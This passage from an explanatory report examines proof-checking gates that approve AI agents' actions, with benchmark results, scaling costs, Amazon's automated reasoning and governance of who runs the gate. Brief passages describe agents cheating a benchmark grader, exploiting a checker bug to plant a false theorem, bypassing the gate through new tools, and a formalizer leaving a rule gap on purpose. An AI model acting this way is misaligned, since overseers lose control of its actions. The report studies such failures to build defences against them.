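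The experiments measured how well AI models could write the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted all the final proofs and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each part. The models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. The researchers also gave the finished program both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

One accepted specification was partly empty. It contained a rule about the entries in a certain record, but the program, as formally described, never wrote to that record, so the rule was true whatever the agent did. The specification had passed three automatic quality checks, two of which were designed to catch specifications that are empty or too weak. The AI that wrote this safety rule could see the program's code. When it couldn't, the rule it wrote for the same example did apply to the agent's actions. Moon and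 Varshney propose also checking that each record in a rule can contain something.

### When a separate proof is worth the trouble

The three designs divide the work differently:

| | Proof-Carrying Contracts | Executable Proof-Constrained Actions | Containment Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shows that an action is safe | The agent, with a new proof for each call | A solver, for each action | People or AI tools, once in advance |
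| What the agent may do | Any listed call that it can prove safe | Any listed action that the solver finds consistent with the rules | Any listed action that passes the software's fixed tests |
| Main software to trust | Kernel, gate, control step and sandbox | Z3, translator and gate | Dafny, its compiler and the code that passes on actions |
| Evidence so far | Theorems checked in Lean | Two small scenarios | Four runs that produced verified specifications |

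All three also need a good policy, an accurate model of what each action does, and a way to ensure that the action that runs is the one that passed the check. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Mengting Wu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the last of these. In its scheme, an approval applies to one exact action, and the system checks again just before execution that the approval is still valid. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval led to exactly one payment. The scheme doesn't stop an agent from acting without any approval, so whoever sets up the system has to prevent that.

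The argument for requiring a separate proof each time is that it gives the agent more freedom. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, with the same models and view, no safe gate can allow a call whose obligation is false. A fixed rule may well allow fewer calls than the obligation does. For example, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps the family within 2,000 euros, but it forbids one night at 900 and two at 500, which would cost 1,900.

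Fixed rules can do more than that example suggests. A program could add up the commitments, allow any booking that keeps the total within 2,000, and look up the hotel's rating. It would accept the same bookings as a system requiring proofs. In most of the paper's worked examples, the obligation amounts to a similar test, and a method like Containment Verification could prove that test correct once. The agent would then not need to find proofs, and no request would expire while it looked for one.

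Separate proofs become useful when nobody can write a rule that covers all the good cases. Suppose the agent wants to install a new program to handle payments for the next year. No fixed test can determine, for every program, whether it will keep the balance above 300. But the agent can supply a proof based on an invariant, like the one for the account with delayed fees, and the gate can check it.

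An owner can also combine the approaches. If somebody has proved that a simple test guarantees safety, the agent can cite that theorem and show that its payment passes the test. Routine payments then need only a short standard proof, and the agent has to search for a new proof only when it proposes something the theorem doesn't cover.

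## What checking at scale would require

A gate for one bank account needs one specification, one world model and a computer that checks a few short proofs a day. But if a company runs 10,000 agents that pay bills, order stock and change software, the agents have to find proofs quickly enough to get their work done, and the gate has to check proofs as fast as they arrive. People also have to keep the specifications and models accurate as the business changes.

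### Producing the proofs

The vericoding benchmark is the largest test of whether AI systems can supply proofs in bulk, and Tegmark quoted its main results in his 2025 talk. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine models to write a program for each one, with a proof that the program meets the specification. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

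| Language | Specifications collected | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% |

The 82 per cent that Tegmark quoted for Dafny combines the successes of all nine models, and no single model reached it. The percentages cover only tasks that passed quality checks and leave out 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original task.

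Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the routine reasoning, which probably explains part of its lead. The three languages were also tested on partly different tasks, whereas *AlgoVeri* uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny, while the best result in Lean was 11.7 per cent.

Agents that can run the checker and read the libraries did much better in 2026. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) translated 159 Rust programs into Lean with an automatic tool and wrote the specifications by hand. Each agent could use its tools up to 100 times to prove that a program met its specification. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0 per cent of the programs (89.2 per cent of the smaller ones and 50.0 per cent of the larger ones). The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 3.8 per cent under the same limit.

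The 73.0 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 17.9 per cent in the vericoding benchmark, since these agents didn't have to write the program. The gap between the two Claude models is better evidence of progress. The translation also ignores rounding and treats many whole numbers as unlimited in size, so a proof wouldn't rule out a total becoming too large for the computer to store.

In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave several models 100 tasks from existing verification projects. Three models solved all 100, and the cheapest of these runs cost 62 dollars. But only 88 of that run's proofs relied on Lean's standard axioms alone. The other 12 also depended on something else, such as an unproved placeholder already in a project's own lemmas, so a gate that allows only the standard axioms would reject them.

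High scores can also depend on how much help the agent gets. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 93.9 per cent of an earlier Verus benchmark that supplied the lemmas each proof needed. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed such lemmas step by step from six verified projects. Even a simple function that tests whether a list is sorted relied on 17 lemmas. As more lemmas were removed, agents succeeded less often and spent more. With a budget of 5 dollars per attempt, the strongest agent still proved 52 of 60 sampled results from scratch. Most of the difficulty was in the few results that rested on long chains of lemmas, and the agent scored 35 per cent when each result was weighted by the length of its chain.

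Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-file projects to write and verify, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Many of the remaining specifications needed an invariant shared across the project, which the agent never found. The grader rejected 14 per cent of the remaining specifications because the agent had cheated.

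A gate has to be as strict as the count of completed projects, which includes only projects that are fully finished. If an action is safe only when ten conditions hold and the agent proves nine, the gate must block the action.

### When no proof arrives in time

More time doesn't always help. The best agent in Vero had completed 25 projects after 45 minutes, and it completed only two more in the next 45.

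In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, a request expires if its proof comes too late, and only the control step keeps running. An expired request may mean a late fee for the owner of the bank account, but doing nothing is more dangerous for an agent that balances supply and demand on a power grid. Such an agent needs a fallback that people have proved safe in advance, and the gate must switch to it early enough for it to work. The fallback will usually perform worse than the agent, so frequent switching would remove much of the reason for using the agent.

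Sometimes no proof arrives because the rules contradict each other. Ye and colleagues let agents report this by proving that no program can meet all the specifications. If S₁, …, Sₙ are the specifications and p stands for a program, the agent has to prove that

¬∃p (S₁(p) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(p)).

They used such proofs to find mistakes in their own benchmark. A gate could accept them as complaints about its rules. Suppose the owner of the account with 500 adds a rule that the agent must pay every bill on the day it arrives. If a bill for 250 comes in, the agent can prove that it can't pay the bill and also keep at least 300 in the account. The owner then knows to change a rule instead of waiting for a cleverer agent. This works only for rules that are too strict, because an agent that benefits from a weak rule has no reason to report it.

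### A thousand checks a second

If each of the company's 10,000 agents proposes an action every ten seconds, the gate receives 1,000 proofs a second. If each check takes 50 milliseconds of processor time, the checks keep 50 processor cores fully busy. Lean's official checker took 14 seconds on one small file in the Arena. If every check took that long, the gate would need 14,000 cores, or 42,000 if it ran three checkers that were each that slow.

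| Time per check | Cores for one checker | Cores for three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 50 | 150 |
| 14 seconds | 14,000 | 42,000 |
| 50 milliseconds for 99% of proofs, 14 seconds for 1% | about 190 | about 570 |

In the last row, the slow 1 per cent of proofs account for about three-quarters of the work. The gate's limit on computation per proof therefore matters more than the time a typical proof takes. The company would also want spare cores, because a gate with exactly 50 cores could never clear the backlog from a busy minute.

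Even the slow case is affordable. If a core costs 5 cents an hour, 14,000 of them cost 16,800 dollars a day, or about 0.02 cents per action. Finding the 86.4 million proofs that the agents submit each day would cost far more, about 54 million dollars at 62 cents each, the average in Lwin's cheapest complete run. Nearly all actions would therefore have to reuse a theorem already proved, with the agent only filling in the details. If one action in 10,000 needed a new proof, finding proofs would cost about 5,400 dollars a day.

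Time is just as tight. An agent that acts every ten seconds can't spend several minutes searching for a proof each time.

### How Amazon answers a billion questions a day

Amazon already runs automated reasoning at a larger scale than this. Its cloud customers write policies that determine who may access their stored data. A system called Zelkova translates a policy and a question about it into logic, then passes the result to solvers such as Z3, which handle satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problems. Neha Rungta, then a director of applied science at Amazon, described the system in a talk, *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022).

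The solver cvc5 alone now handles about one billion calls a day across several Amazon services, according to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. That is about 11,600 a second, nearly 12 times the rate in the example. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* reports that the company's automated reasoning handles billions of queries a day in total.

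These questions are easier to settle than most obligations an agent might face. Amazon's own services send Zelkova the same few repeatedly, such as whether a policy gives the public access to a customer's data. The solvers also accept only a restricted logical language. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post by the formal verification company Galois, explains that an SMT solver can answer simple kinds of question without anyone writing a proof, whereas Lean can express nearly all of mathematics but somebody has to find the proof. Finally, a policy is an exact text with exact rules, so Zelkova doesn't need to model parts of the world such as hotels or human biology.

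When someone tries to open a file, a separate Amazon program called the authorization engine applies the policies to the request without running a solver. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the engine handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second. Amazon has proved the engine correct, so individual requests don't need their own proofs, much as in Containment Verification.

Zelkova usually answers within a few hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds. If the solver runs out of time while checking whether stored data is publicly accessible, Amazon's storage service treats the data as public and restricts access to it. This is cautious, but a slower solver can shut out legitimate users.

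Rungta describes how this nearly happened when Amazon wanted to replace an older solver, CVC4, with cvc5. Amazon compared them on about 15,000 queries. cvc5 finished some queries that CVC4 could not, but ran out of time on others that CVC4 could answer. Customers could have lost access to their own data without having changed anything. The cvc5 developers restored a missing rule, but cvc5 still took twice as long on many easy queries. Amazon therefore kept both solvers and uses whichever answer comes first. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who works on cvc5, told Amazon Science that a change to the code makes the solver do better 80 per cent of the time and worse 20 per cent of the time.

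A gate's owner would need to test new checkers in the same way, but couldn't copy Amazon's solution of taking the first answer, which is reasonable if every solver is trustworthy. An owner who runs three checkers in case one has a bug needs all three to accept a proof, and so has to wait for the slowest.

### Keeping specifications and models up to date

The standard example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving it correct had taken about 20 person-years. Some 11 of these went into the proof itself, and the rest mostly into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Verifying a change that affected less than 5 per cent of the code took about another person-year, because the change broke assumptions used throughout the proof.

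AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, but people still have to check the specifications. In AutoSpec, the average program has 171 lines of Rust and the average specification has 87 lines of Lean, so the specification people must check is about half as long as the program.

The Galois post describes the same burden. Its author had Claude formalize an old research paper, and more than 60 per cent of the resulting Lean code consisted of definitions, which somebody would have to compare with the paper. The author thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand, because the agent's rare conceptual mistakes spread through the code before anyone noticed. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a wrong definition can still pass every check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote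 and proved correct in the language SPARK. The proofs missed defects, including an encoder that worked for only one choice of parameters.

World models also go out of date. Suppose the bank raises its maximum fee from 5 to 8. If nobody updates the model, the gate will still allow a payment of 195, and the balance can fall to 297. The owner has to update the model before the new fee takes effect and withdraw every stored theorem that assumes the old fee. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording which guarantees depend on which assumptions, so that when a payment company changes its rules, people can see which contracts to review.

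Formal specifications can make software easier to update. AWS reports that one of its teams used to release updates three or four times a year. After writing a formal specification of its system, the team felt confident enough to release them every one to two months.

### Rechecking proofs after a patch

When developers fix a soundness bug in a checker, its earlier verdicts may be wrong. The company's gate would have to recheck 86.4 million proofs for each day it might have run the faulty version. With 50 cores at 50 milliseconds a proof, rechecking a month's proofs would take another month. Finishing within a day would take 1,500 cores, in addition to those handling new requests. The company would also have to store every proof, or 864 gigabytes a day at 10 kilobytes each.

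The most urgent job is rechecking the library of theorems that new proofs are allowed to cite. Suppose an agent used the bug to add a false theorem, such as "every payment leaves at least 300". The patched checker would reject the proof of that theorem, but the gate normally doesn't recheck it. New proofs could still cite the theorem, so harmful payments would pass even after the repair. The gate should therefore stop using the library until the patched checker has checked all of it, then remove every theorem that fails and everything that depends on it. This needn't take long, since even Lean's official checker can check a library as large as Mathlib in about half an hour.

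Rechecking the proofs of past payments can show which agents exploited the bug and what they did. A failed recheck doesn't prove that an agent cheated, because a new version of the checker may also reject valid proofs. Lean's August limit on the size of numbers could cause this.

The company also has to decide what to do between learning of a bug and installing the fix. Even when developers fix a bug quickly, a careful owner will want to test the new version first. In the meantime, the gate could refuse all new kinds of proof and allow only routine actions that pass a fixed test.

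### Proofs that are correct separately and wrong together

Checking protects the company only if every action goes through the gate. AWS achieves this within its own systems, where the authorization engine handles every request that reaches its cloud. This is harder for agents that send emails, use other companies' websites and talk to employees. Each new tool or password can let an agent bypass the gate, so the company needs an up-to-date list of them and a way to withdraw access quickly.

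Even with no way round it, a gate can approve two actions that are safe separately but harmful together. Suppose agents A and B share the account with 500, which must keep at least 300, and each wants to pay a bill of 120. Each sees a balance of 500 and proves that

500 − 120 − 5 ≥ 300.

Both proofs are correct under their world models' assumption that nothing else changes the account. If the gate makes both payments, up to 250 leaves the account, and as little as 250 may remain.

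The repair is to keep one shared record of the money already promised. Let b be the balance and r the amount reserved for payments that the bank hasn't yet taken. The gate allows a payment of m only if

b − r − m − 5 ≥ 300,

and then adds m + 5 to r. After A's request, r is 125. B's request must now satisfy 500 − 125 − m − 5 ≥ 300, so B can pay at most 70, and the gate refuses the bill of 120.

The invariant b − r ≥ 300 works like the one for the account with delayed fees. The gate's test preserves it at each reservation, and a payment the bank takes never lowers b by more than it lowers r. The balance therefore stays at or above 300 no matter how many agents share the account.

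The gate must test the condition and make the reservation as one indivisible step. If it tested both requests before recording either, both would pass. Agents still find proofs about such steps difficult. *VerusWeave* (2026) tested coding agents on repairing proofs about programs that do several things at once. There were seven focused tasks that every agent initially failed, and all seven involved indivisible operations.

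Sharing a record can also slow approvals, and extra processors don't help. Suppose a proof mentions the current balance and takes a second to find and check. Every payment changes the record and makes the other agents' proofs out of date, so the gate can approve only about one payment a second from that account. Agents can avoid this by proving a more general statement, that a payment of m is safe whenever at least m + 5 is available above the 300 and existing reservations. Other agents' payments don't affect that proof, so the gate only has to compare m + 5 with the available amount just before it pays.

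Alternatively, the owner could give each agent 100 of the available 200 in advance. The agents would no longer need a shared record, and each could pay up to 95. But neither could pay the bill of 120, even if the other had spent nothing.

Agents can share a budget easily because a single number is enough to track it. Disclosure is harder to track. One agent might publish a list of purchases by customer number, and another a list of customer numbers with names. Each list may be harmless alone, but together they reveal what each customer bought. To prevent this, the shared state has to record what every agent has published, and the specification has to cover what people could work out from all of it. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no shared record.

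Ciliberto and colleagues develop their design for one agent under one contract. Moving from separately checked parts to a whole system is also a problem in verified software. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) uses coding agents to help verify the parts of large programs, and describes combining the results into formal guarantees for the whole program as a key research challenge.

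### Who writes the rules and who runs the gate

A company that builds an agent earns more if the agent completes more work. If the company also wrote the specification and ran the gate, it would have a reason to loosen the rules whenever the gate blocked too much of the agent's work, and people outside the company would have little way of knowing.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a client and the company supplying the agent sign the same formal contract and let a third party run the gate. Both can inspect the gate's code beforehand, then use *remote attestation*, in which special hardware reports exactly which software a machine is running, to confirm that the third party is using that code. On this view it doesn't matter much who hosts the gate, though the parties still have to trust the maker of the hardware, and the host can always switch the machine off. Somebody also has to decide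 when to install a new checker, and the contract could require both parties to approve the change.

Writing the specification takes people who understand both the work and the formal language. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI "formalizers" that draft rules from a plain description and search for results that obey the rules but make no sense, such as a hotel booking for the wrong dates. The owner should probably get the formalizer and the agent from different sources. A formalizer built on the agent's model might overlook the same gaps as the agent, or leave a gap open on purpose.

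For each assumption that nobody can prove, the parties can record who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails. A deposit or insurance could cover the loss if a payment company charges more than it promised. But money is a poor remedy for irreversible harm, and it may not reach people who never signed the contract. Two companies might even keep their prices high through a contract that neither can break. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest that some contracts should need outside approval before a gate can enforce them.

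Amazon's system has much less separation. The company writes the questions, runs the solvers and controls access to the data, although cvc5 grew out of university research. This arrangement is easier to accept because Amazon's customers already trust it with their data, and a wrong answer would damage its business. An AI developer that checks its own agents has a stronger reason to want fewer refusals.

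Complete separation may not be possible, because AI companies also have the best tools for finding flaws, as OpenAI showed when it found flaws in Lean's kernel. To test its checker with equally strong models, an independent operator might have to get them from the agent's developer or one of that developer's competitors.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is now building tools for verified software. These could make specifications and proofs easier to produce for anyone who wants to build a gate, but having the tools doesn't oblige an AI developer to use a gate. Ammann now thinks an international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. Without one, a developer that accepts a gate's delays and refusals has to compete with others that don't.
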